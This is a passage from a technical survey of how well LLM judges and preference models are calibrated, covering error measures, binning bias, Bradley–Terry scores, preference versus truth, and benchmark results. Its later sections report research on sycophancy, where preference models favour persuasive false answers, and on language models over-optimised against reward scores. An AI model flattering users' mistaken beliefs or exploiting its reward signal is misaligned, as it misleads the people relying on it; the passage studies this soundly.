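Ties also make the two kinds of binning give different results. Using the same answers and confidences from one set of multiple-choice questions, Dai and Wang obtained an ECE of .082 for GPT-5.2 with ten equal-width bins and .051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were .115 and .078. When the models rated their confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, the two methods differed by less than .01. The models were answering questions, not judging answers, but ties affect binning in the same way. A histogram of the confidence ratings beside the curve would show the ties.

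### The error measures and what they hide

N is the number of verdicts and B is the number of bins. Bin b holds n_b verdicts. Their mean confidence is conf(b), the share that are right is acc(b), and g_b is the absolute difference between conf(b) and acc(b). Verdict i has confidence c_i, and y_i is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The table shows five measures for the invented judge, again using each decile's mean confidence for every verdict in it. The last column shows the same measures for a judge that gives the same verdicts but always reports 67% confidence, with all its verdicts kept in one bin because their confidences are equal.

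| Measure | Formula | Invented judge | Always 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Σ_b (n_b / N) · g_b | .101 | 0 |
| Equal-mass ECE | (1 / B) · Σ_b g_b, with n_b = N / B | .101 | 0 |
| Maximum calibration error | largest g_b | .19 | 0 |
| Brier score | (1 / N) · Σ_i (c_i − y_i)² | .224 | .221 |
| Log loss | −(1 / N) · Σ_i [y_i ln c_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − c_i)] | .697 | .634 |

*ECE* doesn't show whether a judge is overconfident or underconfident, or where the error occurs. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, notes that ECE is not a proper score. Proper scores, such as the Brier score, reward honest probabilities. A judge that knows its overall accuracy can get a perfect ECE by reporting that figure every time, as the 67% judge does.

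*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) shows this in real data. It compared confidence methods on 842 questions that models answered correctly 28% of the time. With ten bins, stated confidence had an ECE of .033 after correction, about half the .068 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But stated confidence stayed close to the base rate and seldom went above .50. Agreement separated right from wrong answers much better and had a lower Brier score (.147 against .171).

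*Equal-mass ECE* has the same weaknesses. It also averages verdicts from any range with few verdicts together with those from neighboring ranges. If only 20 of 1,000 verdicts had a confidence below .6, they would share a decile with 80 more confident ones, and the average could hide a large error among the 20.

*Maximum calibration error* measures only the worst bin, which may contain just a few verdicts when bins have equal width. Qwen3-235B, one of the judges that Tian and colleagues tested on JudgeBench, had a maximum error of 63.5 percentage points but an ECE of 11.8. With that ECE, the worst bin can't have held more than about a fifth of the verdicts, and it probably held far fewer.

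The *Brier score* needs no bins, but mixes several things in one number. When all verdicts in a bin share one confidence, it splits exactly into three terms:

Brier score = Σ_b (n_b / N)(conf(b) − acc(b))² − Σ_b (n_b / N)(acc(b) − a)² + a(1 − a),

where a is overall accuracy. The first term is the cost of miscalibration, often called reliability. The second is resolution, which measures how far accuracy varies between bins. The third depends only on accuracy. For the invented judge they are .013, .010 and .221. The cost of its overconfidence slightly exceeds the benefit of its sorting, so it scores a little worse than the judge that always reports 67%. With the miscalibration removed and the sorting kept, its score would be .211. One should also check which version of the formula a study uses. Brom sums the squared error over all the options, which for two options gives exactly twice the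 value of the formula above.

*Log loss* also needs no bins and, like the Brier score, is proper, but it penalizes confident errors far more heavily. In the example, the top decile holds 10% of the verdicts and contributes 13% of the log loss. The total of .697 is slightly worse than the .693 of a judge that always reports 50%. A single error at 100% confidence makes the log loss infinite, so studies cap confidence just below 1. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* caps it at 0.999999, which gives each such error a loss of 13.8. A cap of 0.999 would give a loss of 6.9. For a judge that often states 100%, the log loss may therefore depend mostly on the cap.

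The measures can rank judges differently. In Tian and colleagues' results, Qwen3-235B has a slightly lower ECE than DeepSeek-R1 (11.8 points against 12.1), but DeepSeek-R1 has the lower equal-mass ECE (11.4 against 12.2), Brier score (.13 against .16) and log loss (.42 against .52). The differences in both kinds of ECE are too small to mean much on 350 pairs. It makes sense to report a proper score next to the curve and treat ECE as a summary of the curve. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* takes a similar approach, with the Brier score and log loss as its main results.

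### Sampling error in each bin

Each point on the curve is an estimate from a limited number of verdicts. If the true share in a bin is a and the bin holds n independent verdicts, the observed share has a standard error of √(a(1 − a) / n), and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times that. For a true share of .80:

| Verdicts in the bin | Margin | Total for ten bins |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | ± .13 | 350 |
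| 100 | ± .08 | 1,000 |
| 1,540 | ± .02 | 15,400 |

The first row describes JudgeBench, where 350 pairs leave 35 in each decile. With that few, a top decile with a true share of .80 could easily show .70 or .90.

With 100 verdicts per bin, the gap of .19 in the top decile of the invented example is far outside the margin, so the judge is clearly overconfident at high confidence. The gaps in the five lowest deciles are all within their margins, so any one of those points might lie on the diagonal. The difference in accuracy between the bottom and top deciles is .30, with a margin of about .13, so accuracy does rise from the bottom decile to the top. The difference between the ninth and tenth deciles is only .01, with a margin of .11, so the data can't show whether accuracy is still rising there, leveling off or even dipping.

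The formula fails when every verdict in a bin is right, since it then gives a margin of zero. An exact binomial interval for 35 right verdicts out of 35 runs from .90 to 1.

### Why binned error is biased in small samples

ECE averages the absolute values of the gaps, so chance errors above and below the diagonal add up instead of canceling. For a perfectly calibrated bin, the expected absolute gap is about 0.8 times the standard error. A perfectly calibrated judge with the example's ten mean confidences would therefore have an ECE of about .03 on 1,000 pairs and about .05 on 350.

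In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, generating 200 results each time and measuring ECE with 15 equal-width bins. The measured error was systematically well above zero. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE is least trustworthy for the best-calibrated judges, the ones we would most like to identify. They also found that detecting a miscalibration of 2% takes more than 10,000 items, and that with fewer than 500 items only a miscalibration above 10% is reliably detectable. These thresholds apply only roughly to ordinary ECE, because their error measure is the square root of the average squared gap.

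Using fewer bins reduces the noise but introduces the opposite bias, because errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose half the verdicts in a wide bin have a confidence of .72 and 80% of them are right, while the other half have a confidence of .78 and 70% are right. Each half is off by .08, but the bin's mean confidence is .75 and 75% of its verdicts are right, so its gap is zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the apparent error. It also finds that once the bins are fine enough to reveal the miscalibration, splitting them further weakens the test, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of bins.

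An ECE that grows with the number of bins is therefore ambiguous. For GPT-5.2, Dai and Wang report .082 with 10 equal-width bins, .095 with 15 and .102 with 20. The finer bins may have exposed real errors that had cancelled out within the wider bins, or they may have added noise.

Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers gave consistently less bias than bins of equal width, because confidence figures bunch near the top and leave few answers in the lower equal-width bins. Noise also makes the squared gap in a bin too large by a(1 − a) / n on average, so another remedy is to subtract an estimate of that excess, acc(b)(1 − acc(b)) / (n_b − 1). In the invented example, this correction lowers the root-mean-square gap from .115 to .106. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses a similarly corrected estimate of the squared error. This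 estimate is approximately normally distributed in large samples, which makes it possible to calculate a confidence interval.

A third method, which Roelofs and colleagues call the sweep, starts with two bins and adds more as long as the share of right verdicts keeps rising from bin to bin. It had the smallest bias in their realistic simulations, but it assumes that the true curve rises. A rising curve drawn with the sweep's bins is therefore not evidence that a judge's accuracy increases with confidence.

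None of these methods removes the difficulty completely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states that no estimator of squared calibration error can be reliable at a given sample size without some assumption. Intuitively, the true curve might swing above and below the diagonal too finely for the data to reveal. A simple check is to simulate many sets of verdicts from a calibrated judge, using the same confidence figures and making each verdict right with exactly the stated probability, and compute the ECE of each set. The typical simulated ECE is .03, far below the invented judge's .101. An ECE of .04 on the same 1,000 pairs would be much weaker evidence of miscalibration.

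### Repeated questions

The margins above assume independent verdicts, but many datasets reuse a question with several false answers, judges or prompts. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) collects 30 judgements for each item, from five judges under six conditions. A judge with a fixed misconception will tend to misjudge every pair built from the same question, often at similar confidence, so the errors will fall in the same bin.

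Correlation between verdicts on the same question can greatly reduce the information they provide. If n verdicts include m from each question, and the correlation between outcomes within a question is r, the effective number of verdicts is n / (1 + (m − 1)r). For example, if the 100 verdicts in a top decile come from 20 questions, five from each, and r is .5, the effective number is about 33. The margin of error on a share of .80 then grows from .08 to about .14.

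The usual solution is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole questions with replacement, keeps all the verdicts on each, and recomputes the deciles and the shares. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the results gives the interval for each point. *OSCAR* also computes intervals that allow for dependence among judgements of the same prompt.

Clusters can also be judges or subjects. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tested 448 transfers of a correction from one subject to another, but they came from only eight judges and eight subjects with 40 items each, so it resampled judges and subjects instead of transfers. Each test set had 24 items in four bins, or six per bin. At a true share of .80, six verdicts give a nominal margin of .32. The study interprets its binned errors only in aggregate.

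## What a well-calibrated preference judge looks like

Preference models are convenient for studying calibration because their scores convert directly into probabilities, which researchers can compare with thousands of human choices. This comparison usually tests calibration to human preference, not to truth.

### From a score difference to a probability

A preference model reads a question and one answer and returns a single number, the score. For two answers to the same question, let d be the first answer's score minus the second's. The function that converts a difference between logits then gives the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first answer:

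P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−d).

| Score difference d | Predicted probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | .50 |
| 1 | .73 |
| 2 | .88 |
| 3 | .95 |
| 4 | .98 |

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 article on paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, and a score difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Training fits the scores to recorded choices. The usual loss for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the answer the person chose. If the scores differ by 3, the loss is 0.05 when the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 3.05 when they chose the other. If a share p of people prefer the first answer, the expected loss is smallest when the score difference d is ln(p / (1 − p)), because the formula then gives that answer a probability of exactly p. For a 60–40 split, d is only 0.41. Training therefore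 moves the model towards calibration, at least on pairs like those in its training data.

Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Doubling every score turns a difference of 2 into 4, which raises the predicted probability from .88 to .98. The preferred answers stay the same, so a test of accuracy would miss this error.

The scale can also vary between questions. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge compare documents that might answer a search query, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores separately for each query. The judge also answered five yes-or-no questions about every document, such as whether it directly answers the query. Because these five questions were the same for all queries, the answers could be used to put all the scores on a common scale. A raw difference of 1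 equaled about 0.9 units on that scale for some queries and 2.7 for others. Predicting the judge's yes-or-no answers from the raw score alone gave an ECE of .371, and using the common scale reduced it to .017.

### The 2022 preference-model curves

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the formula on a large set of human choices. Crowd workers chatted with Anthropic's language models and picked one of two replies at each turn. In some conversations they chose the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke harmful output and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers trained preference models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on these choices. They held out 35% of the comparisons for the calibration curves.

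Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reply the workers preferred also had the higher score, against the score difference d. A perfectly calibrated model would follow the curve 1 / (1 + e^−d) instead of the diagonal used in other calibration plots. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve closely, and the paper calls them "very well calibrated". Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were "slightly under-confident", so at a difference of 2 the workers agreed with them somewhat more often than the predicted 88%. These descriptions are based on the plot, and the paper gives no ECE to measure how far the models were from the curve.

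Bai and colleagues do not explain why the mixed models did worse. They mention that the data on harmful replies have a distinct distribution, and that a model trained on only one kind of data does much worse than chance on the other. A mixed model therefore has to infer from the conversation which standard applies. Uncertainty about this might shrink its score differences, though that is only a guess. The two curves also used different test pairs, because each model was tested on the kind of data it had trained on, so the training data may not fully explain the difference.

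Accuracy fell as the researchers raised the minimum score that both replies in a pair had to exceed. They give three possible causes: good replies may be harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores.

The last cause is compatible with perfect calibration. If two good replies typically differ by 0.5, the formula gives 62% accuracy, so a well-calibrated model should be right on about 62% of such pairs. Falling accuracy therefore doesn't establish miscalibration. Checking for it would require a separate calibration curve for the high-scoring pairs. Elsewhere in the paper, Bai and colleagues do interpret their curves as showing worse calibration at high scores, which they attribute to a lack of data there.

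This matters because developers use the scores as a reward when training language models. To test how far to trust the scores, the researchers split their comparisons in half and fitted a preference model to each half. They then trained a language model using one preference model's scores as the reward, and scored its replies with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the preference model used for training gave higher scores than the other. In a separate test with crowd workers, the scores predicted much larger improvements than the workers' choices showed.

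Part of that overestimate may come from adding up differences. Suppose reply A scores 2 above reply B, and B scores 2 above C. The formula predicts an 88% preference for the higher-scoring reply in each pair, and both predictions may be accurate. It then predicts a 98% preference for A over C, but people's preferences may not necessarily add up this way, and Bai and colleagues expect the true preference to be weaker. A curve drawn from ordinary pairs is therefore evidence that the probabilities are accurate for similar pairs, but much weaker evidence for replies that a developer has optimised against the scores.

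### The share of people as the target

A judge's probability can be right or wrong even on a matter of taste, where there is no correct answer. If 60 of every 100 people prefer the first of two poems, a calibrated judge should choose that poem with 60% confidence. A judge that reports 95% is overconfident, even though it picks the more popular poem.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume in *How Humans Help LLMs* that each pair of answers has a preference probability p, the share of the population that prefers the first answer, and that one annotator's label is a random draw from that population. So an annotator who disagrees with the majority has not necessarily made a mistake.

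Under this assumption, the calibration curve depends on which label a study uses. For example, suppose people split 60–40 on each of 100 pairs of poems, and a judge always picks the more popular poem with 60% confidence. A randomly drawn person agrees with the judge on about 60 pairs, so it is calibrated against individual preferences. If a study scores the same verdicts against majority votes, the judge is right on all 100 and looks badly underconfident.

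Careless annotators distort the target as well. Liu and colleagues model them as people who consider a share η of the pairs properly and toss a coin for the rest. The expected share of labels for the first answer is then

ηp + (1 − η)/2.

With p = .90 and η = .80, this comes to .82, so a judge calibrated to these labels reports 82% on a pair where careful people would split 90–10.

How often a judge should be unsure depends on the dataset. Liu and colleagues used preference probabilities that either came with the data or were produced by calibrated preference models. They found that most pairs in the PKU dataset were close to an even split, while preferences in the Skywork dataset were mostly clear. A calibrated judge should therefore report confidence near 50% on much of PKU, and it can't be expected to match individual labels there very often.

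Calibration to the share of people who prefer an answer also depends on which people are counted. At one point in Bai and colleagues' project, roughly 20 crowd workers had produced about 80% of the data. The company's researchers agreed with the crowd workers on only about 63% of the comparisons that both labelled, so a preference model calibrated to the workers could be miscalibrated for the researchers. Bai and colleagues also dropped every comparison on which a worker chose the weakest available preference. If those pairs were close to even splits, the calibration curves would look worse on data that included them.

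Schmidt and colleagues tested a similar target by asking 46 annotators to grade single documents and comparing an LLM judge's calibrated score with the share of grades at "useful" or better. If the score is well calibrated, about 30% of the grades for documents scored near .30 should reach that level. Over 7,080 grades, the ECE was .054, with a 95% interval from .042 to .071. The documents were search results, so the figure may not carry over to judges of chatbot answers, but it shows that an LLM judge's scores can track how far people disagree.

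### Training a judge to predict the share

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained LLM judges to read two answers and write the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer the second. They argue that the usual training, which gives the judge one winner per pair, discards the difference between an 80–20 split among annotators and an even one.

They tried two training methods with the same number of votes. For supervised fine-tuning, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts and trained the judge to write the resulting share, such as 0.7. For reinforcement learning, they collected one vote on each of 50,000 prompts and rewarded the judge according to how well its probability p matched the vote y, coded 1 if the annotator preferred the second answer and 0 otherwise. One version of the reward was

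1 − (p − y)²,

which is 1 minus the Brier score for that vote. An output without a readable probability earned 0.

Single votes are enough because a judge earns the highest average Brier reward by reporting the true probability. On a pair with a 60–40 split, a judge that reports .60 earns .76 on average, compared with .75 for reporting .50 and .60 for reporting 1. The judge gets only single votes, not the split, but across many similar pairs it earns the most by learning to predict the split. Li and colleagues also tried a reward based on log loss.

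They fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and tested them on 1,000 new prompts with ten votes each. The table compares these judges with the same models before fine-tuning. Squared error is the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the share of votes.

| Method | Gemma, squared error | Gemma, ECE | Qwen, squared error | Qwen, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
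| Stated percentage | .126 | .118 | .182 | .185 |
| Stated percentage after reasoning | .107 | .087 | .157 | .169 |
| Token probabilities | .116 | .129 | .178 | .210 |
| Token probabilities, rescaled | .084 | .083 | .117 | .153 |
| Fine-tuning on ten-vote shares | .097 | .097 | .114 | .134 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | .076 | .088 | .089 | .102 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | .093 | .114 | .119 | .147 |

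Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward gave the lowest squared error for both models. It also raised agreement with the majority vote, from 78% with stated percentages to 87% for Gemma and from 67% to 86% for Qwen. The order of the answers mattered less too, with Qwen's choice staying the same after a swap on 90% of pairs, compared with 50% when the untuned model stated a percentage.

The gain in calibration is less consistent. For Gemma, two simpler methods had a slightly lower ECE than the best fine-tuned judge, although Li and colleagues write that their methods beat the alternatives on every metric. One method asked for a percentage after some reasoning, and the other rescaled the token probabilities by a single number fitted on labelled pairs. For Qwen, fine-tuning was clearly better.

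Li and colleagues conclude that collecting one vote on each of many prompts is better than collecting ten votes on each of fewer prompts, which they attribute to the greater variety of prompts. The experiment can't isolate that cause, because the training method changed along with the data.

The votes in training and in the main test also came from a model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, playing randomly chosen personas. The results therefore show that a judge can learn the preferences of a simulated population, but real people might divide differently. On a separate set of 1,000 items that three human experts each labelled, the Gemma judge with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73% of the time, against 66% for GPT-4, which is much older than today's best models. This test measures agreement with the majority, not whether the judge's reported probabilities match how people split.

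Even on the simulated votes, the judge's probabilities were often far from the vote share. A squared error of .076 corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. Ten votes give a rough estimate of the true share, but the resulting noise can account for at most .025 of the squared error.

A judge can have a low ECE and still be far off on individual pairs. Suppose half the pairs have a 90% preference for the first answer and the other half have a 30% preference for it. A judge that always reports 60% for the first answer is calibrated, but it is off by 30 percentage points on every pair.

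### Calibrated to preference, wrong about truth

When people disagree on a factual question, the split may only reflect what they know. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer an answer claiming that ostriches bury their heads in the sand. A judge calibrated to preference should choose that answer with 70% confidence, whereas a judge meant to favour truth should choose the other answer and could reasonably be almost certain.

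An invented example shows how this can affect a calibration curve. A judge evaluates 300 pairs, each containing one truthful and one false answer, with one of three confidence levels for each verdict.

| Judge confidence | Pairs | People who agree with the verdict | Chosen answer is truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| .60 | 100 | 60% | 58 |
| .75 | 100 | 75% | 68 |
| .90 | 100 | 90% | 55 |

The judge is perfectly calibrated to preference, with all three points on the diagonal and an ECE of zero. Measured against truth, the same verdicts have an ECE of .147, and the curve rises from .58 to .68 before falling to .55.

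Someone who keeps only the verdicts made with .90 confidence will get an answer people prefer 90% of the time but a truthful answer 55% of the time, compared with 60% if they keep all 300 verdicts. Confidence helps predict whether people prefer the chosen answer (AUROC .68), but it predicts whether that answer is true no better than chance (AUROC .49).

The problem is that the judge's target is human preference. Suppose that in the top group, 90% of people agree with the judge whether its choice is true or false. A randomly chosen person would pick the truthful answer on 54% of those pairs (.55 × .90 + .45 × .10 = .54). The judge has correctly predicted the choices of people who have strong, shared preferences but pick the truthful answer only slightly more often than chance. More votes from the same people would only improve its predictions of what they prefer.

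In a real study, 100 pairs per group would be barely enough to detect the drop from .68 to .55 in the top group, because the 95% margin of error on that difference is about .13, as large as the drop itself. The overconfidence would be much easier to detect, since .55 is far below .90.

Li and colleagues also tested their judges on truth, using the JudgeBench pairs. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward was correct on 47% of them, under the usual procedure of presenting each pair in both orders. Gemini-1.5-pro scored 45%, and they take this as evidence that training on preferences did no harm on factual tasks. But they don't include Gemma or Qwen before the training in the comparison, so it can't show whether accuracy went up or down.

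### Convincing false answers

Bai and colleagues evaluated their preference models on separate comparisons designed to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The models chose the better answer in 86% of them, above the average human score of 75%. The 52-billion-parameter model made three confident errors of the kind in the top group, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance.

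The worst case concerned the US presidential election. One reply apologised for not knowing and suggested a web search. The other explained the Electoral College fluently but gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The models strongly preferred the fluent reply. People wrote both replies, but the training data contained only text written by models, so such errors may be rarer on ordinary pairs.

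The workers may have encouraged these errors, since they often preferred replies with broken web links. Bai and colleagues had told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed part of the same data. Sycophancy here means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a mistaken belief. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and used these comparisons to predict the workers' choices. Truthfulness made a reply more likely to be chosen, and so did matching the user's beliefs, which was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. A preference model calibrated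 to these choices will reproduce both tendencies.

They then tested directly whether a convincing false answer could beat a true one. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that all rocks are solid, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how likely the model Claude 2 thought each was to be true. In each test a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers prepared three kinds of reply:

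- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right";
- a correction that explains why the belief is wrong;
- a persuasive paragraph that agrees with the user.

The preference model used to train Claude 2 chose a persuasive false reply over a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually preferred it, but it still chose the false reply 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

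The 95% figure is less informative because a bare correction is a poor answer even when it is true, and a judge of overall quality might reasonably mark it down. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer but still favours the false replies. To make the false replies more convincing, Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that another preference model scored highest, so the rates apply to unusually persuasive falsehoods. They describe no such selection for the explained corrections.

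Five crowd workers compared each false reply with an explained correction, making 1,330 comparisons in all. They could not look anything up, and they were not the user who held the mistaken belief. They tended to prefer the correction, but they too were fallible, and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. More labels from people in this position may therefore not fix a preference model on difficult questions.

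In a further test, a model instructed to deceive wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception, and the preference model picked the one it rated highest. Some of the replies refuted the misconception despite the instruction. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal selector, which takes a truthful reply whenever one exists, would have picked a sycophantic one only about 25% of the time. So the preference model passed over an available truthful reply on roughly half of these misconceptions. But averaged over all the misconceptions, selecting with the preference model made the replies more truthful than not selecting at all.

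Sharma and colleagues call their set of misconceptions a proof of concept and warn that a few of the statements may be true. Their rates are for a preference model from 2023. They also recorded which reply won but did not relate the size of the score difference to truth. Their results therefore support the split between preference and truth in the invented example, but not the fall at high confidence.

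They also found a partial remedy. They added a short exchange before the conversation, in which the user asks for an assessment of factual accuracy alone and the assistant agrees. The same preference model then selected truthful replies more often.

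## Whether LLM judges choose the truthful answer more often as their confidence rises

Most LLM judges choose the truthful answer more often when they report higher confidence, but usually less often than that confidence implies. In other published tests, accuracy matches confidence or stays about the same as confidence rises. The same judge sometimes shows different patterns on different tasks.

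### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

JudgeBench suits the question well, because only one answer in each pair is correct. In the reliability diagrams that Tian and colleagues drew for their 14 judges, most curves run below the diagonal at high confidence. With stated percentages, the ECE ranged from 12 points for Qwen3-235B to 74 for Mistral-Nemo. Seven of the judges show the pattern:

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Highest possible mean confidence (%) |
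|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4 | 11.8 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3 | 18.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | 26.4 | 89.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7 | 39.3 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0 | 47.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.9 | 57.0 | 83.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3 | 74.2 | 94.5 |

The last column is the sum of the two before it. Mean confidence can't exceed this sum, because the ECE is at least the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Mean confidence equals the sum if the judge is overconfident in every bin.

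For 13 of the 14 judges, this limit lies between 82% and 95%, although their accuracies range from 20% to 77%. For the other judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it is 70%. The judges therefore seem to have stated similar confidence regardless of how often they were right, and differences in accuracy account for most of the differences in ECE.

At high confidence, the accuracy of the two most accurate judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, came closest to matching their stated confidence. One put 69% of its verdicts in the top ten points of the confidence scale and was right on 91% of those, but on only about 47% of the rest. The other put 63% there and was right on 88% of those and about 58% of the rest. Two of the study's tables disagree about which judge is which. Both were much less accurate outside the top ten points, so most of their calibration error probably comes from their less confident verdicts.

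Newer models have replaced all 14, which date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current judges.

### Accuracies far below one half

A judge that guesses between two answers should be right half the time, but Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20% of the pairs. The prompt didn't allow ties, so ties can't explain this. Mistral-Nemo is also unlikely to have identified the correct answers and chosen the others, because reversing all its verdicts would then give a judge that is right 80% of the time, better than any of the 14 judges.

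The most likely explanation is JudgeBench's usual rule, which counts it as an error when a judge's verdicts contradict each other after the order of the answers is swapped. Counting unreadable replies as errors could also contribute. Tian and colleagues do not say whether they swapped the order or how they scored contradictions, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

Scoring a judge over two answer orders can change its measured calibration, because the judge reports confidence in one choice but must be right in both orders to be scored as correct. Suppose a judge always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time in each order, which is perfect calibration. If its errors in the two orders were independent, it would be right in both on only 49% of pairs, and its ECE would be 21 points instead of zero.

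Let r be the share of pairs on which a judge is right in both orders and s the share on which it contradicts itself when the order is swapped. Its accuracy is r + s/2 if each pair appears once in random order, and r if contradictions count as errors. Counting contradictions as errors therefore adds s/2 to the ECE of a judge that is overconfident at every confidence level.

If Mistral-Nemo was wrong in both orders as often as it was right in both, its choice changed with the order on about 59% of pairs. Its accuracy in a single random order would then be 50%, and its ECE would be about 44 points instead of 74. It would still be severely overconfident, but some of the most extreme values in the study may be largely due to the scoring rule. Averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders would avoid the problem.

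### TH-Score

Tian and colleagues argue that users mostly act on very confident and very unconfident verdicts, which ECE does not single out. They propose a measure called TH-Score:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage.

Accuracy covers only the verdicts whose confidence is within ε of either end of the scale, and percentage is the share of all verdicts in those ranges. The study mostly uses an ε of 10 points, so the ranges are 0 to 10 and 90 to 100. A judge scores well if it makes many verdicts in these ranges and gets most of them right.

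A judge choosing between two answers should never have less than 50% confidence in its choice, so the low range should be empty. Confidence measured by token probabilities or majority votes can't fall below 50%. Only a percentage the judge states can fall between 0 and 10, and it then contradicts the judge's choice.

If such verdicts did occur, TH-Score would penalize a judge for being calibrated. A calibrated judge that reports 5% confidence is wrong 95% of the time, and those errors lower its score. A more sensible low range for pairwise verdicts would be 50% to 60%, where a calibrated judge is right only slightly more often than chance.

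TH-Score therefore mostly measures how many confident verdicts a judge makes and how accurate they are. It doesn't measure calibration, because a judge that is right on 84% of its confident verdicts gets the same score whether it reported 91% or 99% confidence in them.

Some of the published scores are about half of what the formula gives. GPT-4.1, for example, was right on 83.5% of the verdicts in its target ranges, which held 38% of the total. The formula gives a score of 15.1, but the study reports 7.55. Halving every score would not change the ranking.

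### Judges of five kinds of hallucination

Liu and colleagues tested much newer judges in their October 2026 study of hallucination detection. The test had 9,852 items, each a single response to check for one type of error. The items came from six existing datasets and covered five types of error:

- *Factual contradiction* is a claim that conflicts with verifiable facts about the world.
- *Factual fabrication* is an invented or unverifiable claim, or an overclaim, presented as fact.
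- *Context inconsistency* is a claim that a supplied source contradicts or does not support.
- *Logical inconsistency* is a contradiction within the response.
- *Instruction inconsistency* is a failure to follow an explicit instruction.

Factual contradiction comes closest to truthfulness as defined here, because the judge gets no source and has to know the fact. Context inconsistency tests faithfulness.

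Five of the six judges were decision models, which write no text: Jev from TypeSafe, d1 from Liquid AI, Clef from Cloudflare, Decider from Perplexity, and gpt-6-luna from OpenAI. The sixth, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, is a generative model that wrote out its own probabilities. Judging all the items cost about $31 with gpt-6-sol and between $0.21 and $2.59 with each decision model.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of faulty responses the judge flagged and the percentage of other responses it passed. A judge that guessed at random would be expected to score 50%.

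| Error type | Items | Jev | d1 | Clef | Decider | gpt-6-luna | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 1,621 | 75.0 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 78.9 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| Factual fabrication | 1,616 | 80.7 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| Context inconsistency | 2,675 | 82.5 | 75.8 | 68.2 | 82.7 | 64.0 | 82.7 |
| Logical inconsistency | 1,646 | 69.0 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 73.3 | 67.0 | 77.1 |
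| Instruction inconsistency | 2,294 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 71.1 | 54.2 | 78.9 |

On context inconsistency, three judges had nearly the same score but differed in how often they made each kind of mistake. Decider missed 31.5% of the faulty responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others. gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%, while Jev missed 20.6% and wrongly flagged 14.4%.

This difference affects calibration, which depends on plain accuracy. About 65% of the responses in this set were free of the error, so frequent false alarms lower plain accuracy substantially. Decider was right on about 87% of all items and gpt-6-sol on about 79%. If both had reported the same average confidence, gpt-6-sol would have been more overconfident by 8 points, even though their balanced accuracy was equal.

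The mistakes also depend on the task and on how many errors a response contains. Jev missed 81% of the contradictions in one set of reasoning chains, but wrongly flagged 56% of the responses that had followed their instructions. Among unfaithful responses with one marked error, Decider caught 57% and gpt-6-sol caught 91%. Decider caught 96% of those with three or more.

A single calibration curve combines both verdicts, even though one can be much more reliable than the other. In the larger of the two datasets for factual contradiction, only 120 of 1,244 responses contained the error. Jev missed 42% of these and wrongly flagged 8% of the rest. At these rates, about 95% of its "no error" verdicts were right, but only about 44% of its "error" verdicts were. Separate curves for the two verdicts would be more informative whenever errors are rare.

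### How confidence relates to accuracy in the hallucination study

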